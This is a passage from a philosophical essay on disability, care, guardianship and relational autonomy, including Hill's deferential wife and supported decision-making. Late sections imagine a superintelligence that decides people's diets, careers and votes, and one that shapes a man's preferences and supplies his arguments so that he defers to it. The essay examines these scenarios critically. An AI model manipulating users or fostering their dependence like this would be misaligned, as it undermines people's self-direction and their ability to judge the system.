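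The trials provide fairly strong evidence that letting people who want to run their own care choose, schedule and dismiss their helpers can improve their lives, even without more hours of help. The trials don't show how much of this benefit comes from control itself and how much from being able to pay a relative, such as a daughter.

### Care as paternalism

Anita Silvers, an American philosopher who had polio as a child, thought that an ethics of care would make disabled people's position worse. In a 1995 article, *Reconciling Equality to Difference*, she argued that helping relationships are lopsided even when both sides enter them freely. The helper chooses what help to offer, and the other person can take it or go without. Silvers thought that if society sees disabled people mainly as objects of care, they will have to act as if they need looking after. She expected the result to be a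 worse paternalism (overriding or bypassing people's choices for their own good) than the one care ethics was supposed to replace.

Jenny Morris, a British researcher who uses a wheelchair, objected to the word "care." In the 1990s she argued that caring for someone had come to mean taking responsibility for them, so that people who needed care were presumed unable to choose. She also criticized feminist research that described the burden on women carers and paid little attention to the people they cared for, many of whom were also women. In 2001 she defended an ethics of care, provided it started from disabled people's human rights.

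Silvers's point about lopsided help is hard to answer where there is only one helper or where help comes as charity, but it is much weaker against an arrangement like Cash and Counseling. There the disabled person is the employer, so if she dislikes one worker's terms, she can look for another and keep the money while she looks.

Kittay doubts that buying care can ever be so simple. She says American disability law treats the need for care much as most of us treat our need for farmers, as something we pay for so that we can get on with our lives. Unlike the farmers, whom we never have to meet, an assistant is present in the bedroom and the bathroom. Kittay also notes that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 cites the billions of dollars that dependency costs the country. She suspects that legislators valued independence because it seemed likely to save money.

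The trials give her some support. Allowances raised Medicaid's spending on personal care in most of the groups and doubled it in Arkansas in the first year, mainly because people finally received the care they had been promised in their plans. A government that backs independent living to save money may lose interest if spending rises instead.

Her complaint that the ideal of independence hides the assistants also fits part of the evidence. More than two-thirds of directly hired workers had already been helping their employers without pay. Most were relatives, and they continued to work many unpaid hours on top of the paid ones. Hired relatives reported more emotional strain than agency workers and felt that family and friends did not appreciate them. Brown and colleagues attribute this to family relationships and to feeling always on call. Directly hired workers who were not related to their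 employers reported no more strain than agency workers. Directly hired workers earned about the same as agency workers and were happier with their pay. So some of the hidden work became paid, much of it remained unpaid, and the assistants were not obviously worse off.

Kittay also objects that an ideal of choice leaves out people who cannot make such choices. She argues that if autonomy is the norm for all dealings between people, anyone who falls short of it can only be treated paternalistically. She prefers relations of cooperation and attention. Cash and Counseling tried to include such people through representatives. Nearly 90 percent of the younger adults in Florida had developmental disabilities, and 86 percent of that group named a representative at the start. Their results were good, but in many cases the representative was in control, and other people sometimes answered the participants'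 survey questions. Under this scheme, Sesha's representative would presumably be her mother, who was already choosing her carers. Supported decision-making, in which a person keeps the legal right to decide and gets help deciding, would do more for people who can express some choices.

Kittay also thinks the wish for control can make people overlook what dependence gives them. She retells an interview with the comedian Richard Pryor, who said that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had never felt able to trust anyone, but once he could not cross a room without help, he had to learn. Trust comes more easily, though, to somebody who can afford reliable help. In the trials, people with an allowance seem to have wanted closeness as well as control. Among younger adults in Arkansas who received the money, 27 percent hired only unrelated workers, while the rest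 employed children, parents or other relatives.

### What dying and disabled people say

Oregon allows adults who are expected to die within six months to end their lives with drugs a doctor prescribes. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) counts 400 people who did so in 2025, and lists the concerns recorded on the forms that doctors returned. Loss of autonomy and being less able to do the things that made life enjoyable were each a concern for 89 percent. Loss of dignity was a concern for 65 percent, loss of control over bodily functions for 53 percent, and being a burden for 40 percent. Only 37 percent had inadequate pain control or worried about it.

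This looks like strong evidence for the common opinion that dependence is degrading. That has long disturbed disability activists, because many people live every day with a loss of autonomy and bladder control and have no wish to die.

Sociologists Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people in the United States for *The disability paradox* (1999). Just over 54 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. The paradox is that outsiders consider such lives undesirable. People who rated their lives highly tended to speak of good relationships and a balance between body, mind and spirit, while those who rated them poorly often described pain, fatigue and a loss of control over their bodies.

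Later work includes people who are about as dependent as a conscious person can be. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of the French association for locked-in syndrome, a condition in which people are awake and aware but can move little more than their eyes. Of the 65 whose answers they could analyse, 47 said they were happy. The 18 who said they were unhappy were more often dissatisfied with their ability to get about in the community and with their leisure. Four people asked for euthanasia.

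People without disabilities are poor at predicting how they would feel about living with one. In a 1994 study by Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues, 18 percent of emergency medical staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 percent of people who had such injuries said they were glad to be alive.

The two sets of testimony contradict each other less than they seem to. The people in Oregon had a median age of 76 and were dying, most often of cancer. They were losing abilities fast and had little time to find good assistants or new pleasures. They made up about 1 percent of the people who died in Oregon that year. The form does not record what a patient meant by autonomy or dignity. One may have minded needing help in the bathroom, another may have minded rough or careless help, and a third may have wanted to choose the day of her death.

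The happier testimony also has gaps. People who found severe disability unbearable may have died before anyone could interview them. Bruno's team invited 168 people, and those who did not answer may have been less happy than those who did. In Albrecht and Devlieger's study, nearly half of the participants did not call their lives good or excellent. The testimony still refutes the claim that a life of great dependence must be bad, but it does not show that becoming dependent is no loss.

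### Adaptive preferences

A sceptic can accept these figures and still doubt that they show people are living well, because the answers may reflect adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to bad or narrow options. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen warned that very deprived people may report contentment because they have learned to want little. On this view, a locked-in man who says he is happy has lowered his standards.

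Elizabeth Barnes, an American philosopher who is disabled, answers this objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016). She agrees that adaptive preferences exist. But everyone adjusts to their circumstances, and we normally treat this as good sense. To dismiss a preference as a symptom of deprivation, we need some reason to think that the person's situation is bad. The sceptic's reason is that disability is bad, which is what the testimony disputes, so the argument is circular. The same reasoning would also let a hostile critic dismiss gay people's satisfaction with being gay, by claiming that they had made the best of a misfortune.

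Barnes's reply shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic but does not show that the testimony is accurate. A sceptic might still find reasons for doubt that do not assume the conclusion, for instance if someone praises her life but takes every chance to change it. Barnes's defence also covers only physical disability, not dependence as such. Many disabled people need no personal help, and one could agree that paralysis is only a difference and still think it bad to depend on a careless agency.

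In the Arkansas trial, 47 percent of the agency group's younger members said they were dissatisfied with how they were spending their lives, almost twice the share in the allowance group. If people who need a great deal of help simply learned to be content with whatever they had, the two groups should have been about equally content. The agency group had not resigned themselves to unreliable and sometimes rude workers. Both groups may still have lowered their standards somewhat, but the difference shows that people with severe impairments notice when their situation is bad and say so. This gives us more reason to believe those who say that their situation is good.

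This check only works because the trials had a comparison group. If people had never known another arrangement and nobody near them lived under one, they and anyone studying them would find it harder to tell contentment from resignation.

### The power to dismiss

An assistant has a key to the house and can lift her employer out of bed or leave her there. The employer is safe from domination only if she can recognize bad help and do something about it. Recognizing it is usually easy, because disabled people know their own bodies, often better than a trained worker does. Johnson, for example, knew how she wanted her scarf without any nursing qualification.

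People who direct their own assistants can dismiss them but may struggle to replace them. Brown and colleagues report that people in the trials did dismiss relatives and friends when they had to. But more than 30 percent of adults in each state had left the programme within a year, and those who left by choice tended to do so because they could not find or replace a worker. Even among younger Arkansans in the allowance group, only a little over half said they could easily change their worker's schedule. As Oliver's remark about supermarkets implies, the right to dismiss an assistant is of little use if nobody else will take the job.

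The employer also still depends on whoever funds her allowance. Counsellors had to approve her spending plan, and a legislature could cut the allowance. Her position is better than that of the welfare claimants Edward Sparer represented only to the extent that she can appeal to rules, vote and rely on allies who can take the state to court. Independent living leaves her subject to other people's power, but it gives her direct control over the assistants who touch her body and some political control over those who fund them.

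A superintelligence could follow a person's instructions more faithfully than any human assistant. It would not be tired, rude or late, and it might stop fussing when told to. But an employer who was unhappy with it would have nobody else to hire, and it might know more about her needs than she did.

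## The deferential wife and willing dependence

Harriet McBryde Johnson needed help with almost everything, but she told her helpers what to do. The American philosopher Thomas Hill imagined the opposite case, a woman who can run her own life but gladly leaves that to her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and makes love whenever he is in the mood. When he finds a better job in another city, she moves with him and doesn't count her own friends as a reason to stay. She is happy, takes pride in serving him, and rarely forms interests or ideals of her own. When she does, she thinks them less important than his.

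Hill's essay first appeared in *Women's Liberation*, a 1973 special issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist*. In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (1991) describes the puzzle behind it. Something seems morally wrong with the submissive housewife, but if she sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to complain.

Hill answered that a servile person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being. She may not know she has them, or may value them too little and give them up too readily. People have these rights whatever their talents or achievements, so nobody has to earn this kind of respect. Hill took the idea from Kant, and thought that if people have any duties to themselves, avoiding servility is probably one. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) later added that someone can lack self-respect in other ways. A man may know and value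 his rights and still not respect himself, perhaps because he sees no special merit in himself.

On this account, the wife misunderstands her moral status, but her dependence has not lowered it. Another wife might move to the same city knowing that she was entitled to refuse, and Hill's charge would not apply to her.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the wife is to blame for her deference. Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raised him to share his values. She argues that JoJo is not responsible for what he does, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects this kind of excuse for the deferential wife. It argues that bad circumstances can justify what a person does when others can legitimately interpret it as a protest against an attempt to degrade her, but it is hard to interpret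 the wife's service that way when she serves gladly.

### Love and obedience

Care ethics values attention to other people's needs, and Hill's deferential wife is very attentive to them. The philosopher Jean Hampton worried that an ethics of care could make servility look like a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) describes her reading of Amy, a girl in the psychologist Carol Gilligan's research on moral reasoning. Hampton thought Amy came close to servility because she tries to respond to everybody's needs and always puts her own last. Hampton wanted women to press their own interests, as people do when they bargain, within a theory that gives every person intrinsic value.

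Garnett thinks, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, that devotion can be harmless to autonomy and that obedience is the problem. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat the fact that another person wants something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about. A robber's threat gives his victim the same kind of reason, since she would hand over her ring as readily as her purse if he demanded it. Hill's deferential wife responds to her husband's wishes in the same way, though nobody threatens her.

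Love aims at a person's interests, which may differ from their wishes. Garnett imagines a woman whose elderly father wants to move in with her, although he would be better off in a care home. A loving daughter would refuse, even though obedience would require her to take him in. Garnett also points out that two people can be devoted to each other but cannot fully defer to each other, because if each wants only what the other wants, neither has a wish for the other to follow.

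Some wives are devoted without being obedient. Garnett's "Doting Wife" puts her husband's interests far above her own, but would refuse to help him keep smoking. If he doesn't do the same for her, they both look after his interests and neither looks after hers. Garnett calls this unjust, but he doesn't think she has lost her autonomy, because a parent's devotion to a baby is just as one-sided. By this reasoning, caring for Sesha didn't reduce Eva Kittay's autonomy, however much of her time it took.

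### Relationships as causes of autonomy or as part of it

Many philosophers feel that the wife in Hill's example does not govern her own life, but they find it hard to say why, since nobody forces her to do anything. Theories of relational autonomy offer several explanations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies in two ways.

One familiar classification separates causal theories, on which relationships help or harm a person's autonomy, from constitutive theories, on which other people or social conditions are part of it. Suppose two submissive housewives have the same thoughts and feelings, but only one lives in a country where she could leave her husband. A causal theorist must say they are equally autonomous, while a constitutive theorist can say the woman who could leave has more autonomy.

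The other classification concerns what an autonomous person may choose. Procedural theories allow her to choose anything, including obedience, if she reaches her choice in the right way. Strongly substantive theories rule out some choices because of their content, such as the choice to be a slave. Weakly substantive theories do not restrict what she chooses, but require her to have a certain attitude to herself, such as self-respect.

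Garnett argues that both approaches have difficulty with Hill's deferential wife. If autonomy means rule by one's true self, she may well be autonomous, because deference may be one of her deepest values. If autonomy requires correct values, its defenders must explain why governing oneself badly doesn't count as governing oneself, given that countries often govern themselves badly.

### What each theory requires

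The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people are autonomous when they wholeheartedly identify with the desires they act on. Hill's wife seems to pass this test. But someone would also pass if a hypnotist had implanted both her desires and her approval of them. Later procedural theorists therefore looked at how people acquire their desires and what they do with them.

For Marilyn Friedman, a woman is autonomous when she acts on desires that she has reflected on and endorsed, and that express what she really cares about. This reflection need not be conscious and can involve emotions. Friedman accepts that a woman who stays with a violent husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage may be autonomous, but warns that choices made under coercion are a less reliable guide to what someone cares about. She also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A woman who embraces subservience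 may pass the threshold for autonomy, but she has less of it than a woman who rejects subservience.

John Christman's test concerns the history of a desire. It requires that a person be capable of reflection and that the desire be authentically hers. The desire is authentic if and only if she would not be alienated from it after reflecting critically on how she came to have it. Christman counts her as alienated if she judges the desire to be bad or has a negative emotional reaction to it.

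Paul Benson objected to an earlier version of this test, which depended on whether the person had resisted the desire as it formed, or would have if she had been paying attention. He described an 18-year-old student with good marks and many friends who spends a lot of time and money on her hair and body because she feels she lacks "the right look". She absorbed these standards so thoroughly that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had been paying attention. Christman's newer version has the same difficulty if the student can look back on her upbringing without minding it.

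Diana Meyers defines autonomy as the use of skills that let people discover what they are like, decide what they want to be and direct their lives accordingly. She distinguishes deciding well in particular situations from deciding large questions, such as whether to have children or a career. A girl who grows up thinking that marriage is her only possible future may be good at everyday decisions but never really decide whether to marry. Meyers also thinks that nobody can use these skills properly without self-respect.

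Benson's own theory ties autonomy to self-worth. He imagines an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the medical science behind him, so she comes to believe she is unstable and feels helpless and worthless. She reasons as well as ever, but Benson says she has lost autonomy because she no longer considers herself competent to answer for her conduct. But his student may also pass this test, since she can explain exactly how her appearance meets the standards she accepts.

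Andrea Westlund thinks that autonomous people are ready to answer to others for the commitments they act on. They need not be able to produce reasons on demand or win the argument, and the exchange can take place in their own heads. They only have to answer critics who allow for the situation and whose relationship to them makes sense of the challenge, such as relatives or fellow citizens. Westlund thinks Hill's deferential wife fails this test because, when asked why she always defers, she can only refer back to what her husband thinks. The theory is constitutive, since part of being autonomous is seeing oneself as one of two people who could question each other, but it doesn't require either of them to hold particular beliefs.

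Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires actual power over the important matters in one's life. A medieval serf lacked this power even if he was content, because his lord controlled most of what he did. A newly released prisoner who wants to go back to jail may be autonomous, because nobody is running his life any more. Oshana says that the deferential wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy because she *is* subservient, not because she wants to be.

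Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these theories describe different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination means having the freedom and opportunities to make important decisions and act on them. Self-governance means having the skills to make and carry out such decisions. Self-authorization means regarding oneself as entitled to decide. Her scheme explains why the theorists disagree, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it leaves open whether a person needs all three to be autonomous.

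### Three wives

Suppose Alice, Beth and Clara all defer to their husbands. All three have thought about their marriages and are content. Alice thinks her religion requires a wife to follow her husband. She enjoys defending this to her sister, and she has savings and a legal right to divorce. Beth believes the same and defends it equally well, but under the law where she lives, she would have no money and lose her children if she left. Clara could leave as easily as Alice. She has always felt that she counts for less than her husband, and when her sister asks why she does what he wants, she says he wants it.

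| | Alice | Beth | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Autonomous, because she has endorsed her role, but less so than a woman who rejects subservience | Same as Alice, though it is harder to tell what she really cares about when she has no way out | Autonomous to a limited degree, if deference is what she really cares about |
| Christman | Autonomous, if knowing how she came by her beliefs would not turn her against them | Same as Alice, because the test concerns only her desires and their history | Autonomous, if she could learn why she ranks herself lower and not mind |
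| Meyers | Autonomous, if she used her skills to choose this way of life | Autonomous, unless her situation has damaged her skills | Doubtful, because the skills need self-respect |
| Benson | Autonomous, because she considers herself fit to answer for her conduct | Autonomous, for the same reason | Not autonomous, because she does not think herself worthy to direct her own conduct |
| Westlund | Autonomous, because she responds to criticism | Autonomous, for the same reason | Not autonomous, because her only answer is her husband's wishes |
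| Oshana | Doubtful, because she could take back control but her husband has it now | Not autonomous, because she has no real power over her life | Not autonomous, because her husband runs her life and she lacks self-respect |
| Mackenzie | Has all three dimensions | Lacks self-determination | Lacks self-authorization |

Mackenzie's scheme is the most useful of these for deciding what to do. A better divorce law would help Beth but not Clara, who already lives under one and might gain more from a friend who took her opinions seriously. Alice may not need any help.

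Garnett explains why even Alice's case can look troubling. He compares the deferential wife to a woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier, volunteers in wartime and then has to obey orders. Using the philosopher Clare Chambers's terms, he says such a person has second-order autonomy, because she freely chose this life, but lacks first-order autonomy within it. He also imagines a young man who wants to be an architect but takes over the family farm because he believes he should defer to his father. The young man chose this life himself, but his father helped determine what it would be.

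Garnett would say the same of Alice and Clara. Clara's belief that she counts for less is false, but it could still be her own belief and her own reason for choosing this marriage. If Beth defers only because she cannot leave, she lacks both kinds of autonomy.

### Khader on paternalism

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) objects to theories like Oshana's, which make good social conditions part of autonomy. Feminists want the idea of autonomy to give women a goal and to protect them from interference, and she argues that these theories do neither.

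Relational autonomy is a poor ideal to aim at. Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and asserts herself indirectly, because clients and colleagues might otherwise think her hostile or incompetent. If being autonomous means using whatever opportunities her society offers, she should go along with these expectations, which helps to sustain them. If it means acting as though people already treated her as an equal, she should ignore them, though she may lose cases and promotions as a result.

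The objection about interference is more serious. We usually refrain from overruling an adult for her own good because doing so violates her autonomy. If oppressed women lack autonomy by definition, they lose this protection, while their oppressors keep it. Someone could even claim to increase a woman's autonomy by forcing new options on her. The philosopher Uma Narayan reports that people who favour coercive policies against veiling often argue that the women's lack of options makes their choices less worthy of respect. She describes women who veil partly because their income depends on a shrine, which attracts visitors because of the women's reputation for purity. Abolishing the practice to free them could leave them poorer.

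Oshana replies that social conditions, not the concept of autonomy, reduce people's autonomy. Khader answers that philosophers can choose between reasonable definitions of autonomy and should consider how people will use them. Oshana does sometimes accept the paternalism Khader fears, writing that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to protect a competent person's autonomy from the person's own conduct.

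Natalie Stoljar, another defender of these theories, says that women need the freedom to disobey oppressive norms, but that nobody has to force them to use it. Khader replies that coercion is sometimes the best way to create an opportunity. Compulsory vaccination, for example, gives people the best chance of avoiding rubella, and Chambers has argued that banning breast implants might free women from the expectation that they have large breasts.

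Mackenzie replies that her three dimensions of autonomy show what a person lacks, so that others can supply it without overriding that person's will. Khader says that this works only if self-governance outranks self-determination, and she thinks any such ranking would be arbitrary.

But there is a good reason for the ranking. New options are valuable to Beth largely because she can use her own judgement to choose among them, so a reformer who overrides her judgement defeats much of the purpose of giving them to her. Mackenzie can therefore say that more options do not make up for ignoring what Beth wants. Khader's objection still applies to anyone who adds the dimensions into a single score. Khader is also right that we can say Beth lacks opportunities without saying she lacks autonomy, and putting it that way gives less encouragement to people who would like to decide for her.

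### Herr on devotion to God

Oshana and Westlund tested their theories on a "Taliban woman" who willingly accepts subservience under that regime because she thinks the Quran requires it. Oshana said she could not be autonomous, but Westlund said she could be if she were ready to answer for her beliefs. In *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Herr doubts that many such women existed. She prefers a real case, the Women's Mosque Movement in Egypt, which the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied.

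For the first time in Egyptian history, women in the movement held public meetings in mosques to teach one another Islamic conduct. They practised modesty, patience in hardship and fear of God until these became second nature. Mahmood also described students aged 15 to 22 arguing with their teachers about how far unrelated men and women may mix. But the women accepted that only men could lead prayers or preach to men, and everyone in the dispute agreed that God had commanded feminine modesty.

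Herr thinks that Oshana would have to call these women non-autonomous, because they impose unreasonable role expectations on themselves. Herr argues that Westlund would have to agree, because the women will discuss what God wants but not whether to obey him. If pressed on obedience, they could only refer back to God, as Hill's deferential wife refers back to her husband. Herr concludes that autonomy is a modern Western ideal and a poor test of whether someone is a full agent. She proposes moral capacity instead, the ability to tell right from wrong and to live by one's highest values. She thinks the women submit to religious discipline much as a pianist submits to years of painful discipline in order to play well.

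Herr considers the reply that deferring to an all-knowing God differs greatly from deferring to a fallible husband. She points out that Westlund herself treats the two as similar when a believer only repeats stock answers. But the students did more than that, and Westlund does not expect anyone to have reasons for everything. Garnett notes that everyone eventually reaches values they have no further reason for. If that destroyed autonomy, a secular feminist who could not justify her belief in equality would lack it too. Westlund's theory can probably count more of these women as autonomous than Herr allows.

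Other philosophers reply that saying someone lacks autonomy need not be disrespectful. This answers part of Herr's complaint, since a person can have full moral standing and still have little say over her life. Herr's alternative, moral capacity, also doesn't distinguish Clara from a woman who makes her own decisions, because Clara can tell right from wrong and may think that obedience is her highest duty.

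### Letting a superintelligence decide

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that is much more intelligent than humans and acts in their best interests. People let it decide what they eat, whom they date, what work they do and how they vote, because deciding for themselves would lead to worse results. Krook compares them to the "happy slaves" whom slave owners in the American South described, and argues that no reward could make up for such a loss of autonomy.

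This comparison assumes too much. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His testimony shows that slave owners misread the people they held by force, not that everyone who willingly gives up a decision is secretly miserable. Krook also relies on Frankfurt's idea that free people act on desires they want to have. By that standard, a man who wholeheartedly wants an AI to run his life may be autonomous.

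Suppose Daniel is such a man. Friedman would count him as autonomous if he has thought about the arrangement and it reflects what he cares about. Christman would want to know how he came to prefer it. Meyers would worry more, because Daniel may lose the skills of self-direction if he never uses them. She would care whether the AI chooses his dinner or his career.

Benson and Westlund could accept Daniel's deference more easily than Clara's. Clara thinks that she matters less than her husband, whereas Daniel may think only that the AI has better judgement, and he may be right. He can point to its record when his sister questions him. He doesn't have to think himself incompetent, just as a good chess player doesn't have to think himself bad at chess because he always loses to a computer. Hill would have no reason to call Daniel servile unless Daniel also thought that the AI's wishes counted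 for more than his own rights.

Garnett's distinction between wishes and judgement also seems to favour Daniel. Garnett imagines discovering that his doctor hates him, has prescribed medicine X to harm him and thinks medicine Y would be best. A patient who trusts the doctor's expertise will take Y, following the doctor's judgement rather than the doctor's wishes. If Daniel follows the AI in the same way, he relies on its judgement about his interests rather than obeying its will. But Garnett says that relying on someone's judgement can also undermine autonomy, and he does not try to say when.

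The patient already wants to be healthy and only asks the doctor how. Daniel may ask the AI which career or partner would be best for him, and the answer depends partly on what kind of life he wants. If the AI decides that too, it is choosing his aims as well as the means to them, and it is no longer giving him expert advice.

Oshana would ask whether Daniel could go back to making his own decisions. At first he could, like Alice. But Krook expects institutions to adapt to machines' faster and better decisions and to resist human ones. For instance, employers might stop accepting applications that people had written themselves. Daniel would then be in Beth's position, although nothing in his mind had changed. Friedman's and Christman's tests could miss this change.

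Khader's objection applies here too. If Daniel lacked autonomy simply because he lived under a superintelligence, the superintelligence could use this as a reason to overrule him for his own good, or even to force him to make his own decisions. He should have the same protection from interference as he would if he were independent.

### When the guardian shapes preferences and reasons

So far Daniel's wish to hand over his decisions has been his own. But a superintelligence might have produced that wish, for example by raising him or by talking to him every day for years. It might then supply the arguments he uses to defend that wish.

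This is a harder version of the hypnotist problem. A crude hypnotist's subject would fail Christman's historical test, because most people would be horrified to learn where their new desires had come from. But a skilful guardian could also shape how Daniel felt about his history. Daniel might learn exactly how the guardian had influenced him and feel grateful. He would pass the test only because the guardian had prepared him for it.

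Westlund's test has a similar weakness. Daniel could pass it by listening to critics and giving them thoughtful answers, even if all those answers came from the guardian. Garnett calls this hidden deference. A person may offer good independent reasons for what he does but be moved only by another's wishes. Sometimes the one he defers to has supplied the reasons. Garnett suggests watching such a person over time. If he always finds reasons to do what the other wants, and criticism of those reasons makes little difference, he is probably deferring.

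But Daniel might also agree every time because the guardian was usually right and he understood its arguments. To tell the difference, someone would have to know whether he would have agreed just as readily if it had argued for the opposite. Someone could test him with bad advice, but perhaps only the guardian could design advice with flaws he ought to notice.

Oshana handles this case better, because she counts manipulation as an external obstacle to autonomy. On her account, Daniel could feel free, have plenty of options and still lack control over his life. But she would need to say which influences count as manipulation. Parents also shape their children's desires and teach them reasons, and few people think this alone prevents the children from becoming autonomous.

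Garnett says that Hill's deferential wife may have learned deference from the same people, and in the same way, as her other values, so he sees no reason to think that those people rule her. But he also says that deliberately raising someone to defer is wrong, other things being equal, because it makes a self-directed life impossible for that person. His examples include teaching colonized children to obey their colonizers. A guardian that trained people to defer to it would be doing the same thing, even if they later thanked it. It could avoid this by teaching them to question it and leaving them some decisions that they might get wrong.

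Hill's deferential wife did not get all her ideas about marriage from her husband, and she could hear different ones from a sister or a neighbour. She and anyone worried about her can compare her contentment with that of the people around her, who serve the same purpose as the agency group in the Arkansas trial. If everybody took advice from the same superintelligence, Daniel's sister might disagree with him only when it had advised her to.

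## Adults and peoples placed under guardians

Hill's deferential wife and Daniel hand over their decisions willingly, but a court can take decisions away from an adult who wants to keep them. If it finds her unable to decide for herself, it can appoint a guardian with legal power to decide for her.

Jenny Hatch, a Virginian with Down syndrome, lost the right to make her own decisions in this way in 2012. Until then she had held the same job for five years, kept her own apartment and gone to church, according to *State Guardianship Laws and Supported Decision-Making in the United States* (Martinis, 2021). She worked at a thrift store owned by her friends Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert, who took her into their home after a bicycle accident. The Press Herald reported that a caseworker then moved her to a group home, because the couple believed this was the only way to qualify her for publicly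 funded help. She returned to the couple's home once the funding was approved. Two days later, her mother and stepfather asked a court to let them become her guardians.

They wanted to decide where she lived, what medical treatment she had and whom she saw, and they thought a group home was the safest place for her. While the case went on, the court put her under a temporary guardianship. She could not go to her job or her church. *The Justice for Jenny Trial*, her legal team's account from the National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making, reports that the group home took away her phone and laptop and would not let her see her friends. At first, her new lawyers could see her only if they promised not to discuss the case with her. She ran away from several group homes.

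At the trial in 2013, Hatch, then 29, asked to go back to Morris and Talbert and to her job. She argued that she already made her own decisions with help from people she trusted, and that Virginia law allowed guardianship only as a last resort. Judge David Pugh decided that Hatch, who has an IQ of about 50, did need a guardian, but he took her preferences into account. He appointed Morris and Talbert for one year and gave them power over only medical and safety decisions. Hatch kept all her other rights, and the couple had to help her move towards making the remaining decisions herself.

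Martinis calls Hatch the first person in the United States to defeat a petition for permanent, full guardianship at trial because she used supported decision-making. He was her lawyer, and one of his co-authors was an expert witness for her. However, the judge did not find that she could do without guardians. He changed who they were, what they could decide and for how long. The new guardians were also her employers and owned the house she lived in, which gave them a lot of power over her even though she had chosen them.

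Hatch needed much the same help in the group home as she had at the thrift store. Guardianship took away her control over who helped her, along with her work and most of her social contact. It was justified on the grounds that she couldn't make her own decisions, but it also deprived her of practice in making them, so it may have made her less able to.

### Supported decision-making and Article 12

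Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, describes how supporters may find information, explain it, set out the options, work out what a person wants from her words or behaviour, or tell a bank or a doctor what she has decided. Not everyone writes an agreement with their supporters. Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, once wanted to fight her commitment to a psychiatric hospital. Her father, also a lawyer, pointed out that she would probably have to report a commitment every time she applied to practise law, so she signed herself in voluntarily. She now consults her husband and close friends on important decisions, but deliberately not her parents.

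The law used to treat people as capable only if they could decide without help, even if they chose to take advice. Under supported decision-making, needing help has no bearing on whether a decision is valid. *Between the convention and conventional practice*, a study of Israeli social workers, traces this approach to relational autonomy. A causal theory of relational autonomy is enough to justify the change, because if good support produces the ability to decide, a court that tests someone alone is testing her without the support she normally has.

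Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. Most countries have ratified the convention, though the United States has not.

In 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gave the article a radical reading in *General comment No. 1*. It distinguished legal capacity, the power to hold rights and act on them, from mental capacity, the skill of making decisions. People differ in mental capacity, but the committee held that a lack of it can never justify taking away legal capacity. On this reading, governments may not remove someone's right to decide because of a diagnosis, because her choices turn out badly, or because she fails a test of whether she can understand and weigh the relevant information.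 The committee objected that officials apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that using them means assuming one person can see into another's mind.

The second objection would also rule out the committee's own requirement that doctors get free and informed consent before any treatment, because a doctor cannot tell whether consent is informed without some view of what the patient has understood. The first objection is stronger, because many people without disabilities sign contracts they don't understand and nobody tests them.

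Governments must also abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for a person. Offering support alongside guardianship is not enough. The original comment listed three features of substitute decision-making: a person loses legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against her will; *and* the decision-maker follows her supposed best interests instead of her own wishes. In 2018 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities corrected "and" to "or", so any one feature is enough. In Hatch's case, Judge Pugh's order quoted an expert who said that guardians should make the choice she would make herself, not the one they thought best for her. The order therefore lacked the third feature and might not have met the original definition, but it meets the corrected one because it took away her power to make medical decisions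 for a year.

### The dispute over abolishing guardianship

When nobody can tell what a person wants, the UN committee says others must act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. This suits Sesha Kittay better than a test of understanding would, since the people who know her can tell that she likes music and wants to hold her own cup. But her behaviour gives little guidance on whether she should have an operation. Somebody else has to consent or refuse, and calling that person an interpreter doesn't make the decision Sesha's. Doing so may also make the decision harder to challenge, because a guardian who uses his own judgement can at least be asked to defend it.

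Kohn thinks people who want to abolish guardianship often compare its worst cases with the best cases of supported decision-making. Every American state allows limited guardianship, which covers only some decisions. Modern laws also generally require guardians to choose as the person would have, unless this would cause harm. However, courts still grant full guardianships that are almost never legally appropriate, and many guardians probably do not meaningfully consult the people they decide for. Martinis cites estimates that the number of American adults under guardianship rose from 500,000 in 1995 to 1.5 million, and a study in which more than 90 percent of the guardianships sampled were full. These laws are a weak defence of guardianship if judges have ignored them for so long.

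Kohn worries more about the laws that American states have passed to promote supported decision-making. Several allow a supporter to enforce a decision without involving the disabled person. She imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps bringing it up. One day, after a quarrel with the friend, the person says he doesn't want to see him again. The supporter blocks the friend's number and never mentions the matter. Friends normally make up after a quarrel, but these two may not get the chance.

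The UN committee's safeguards would not clearly prevent this. They protect people against "undue influence", which the committee recognizes by signs of fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation. A supporter can influence someone by patiently raising a subject twenty times, choosing when to ask and when to stop. He may show none of these signs, except perhaps manipulation, and he may sincerely believe that the friend is bad company.

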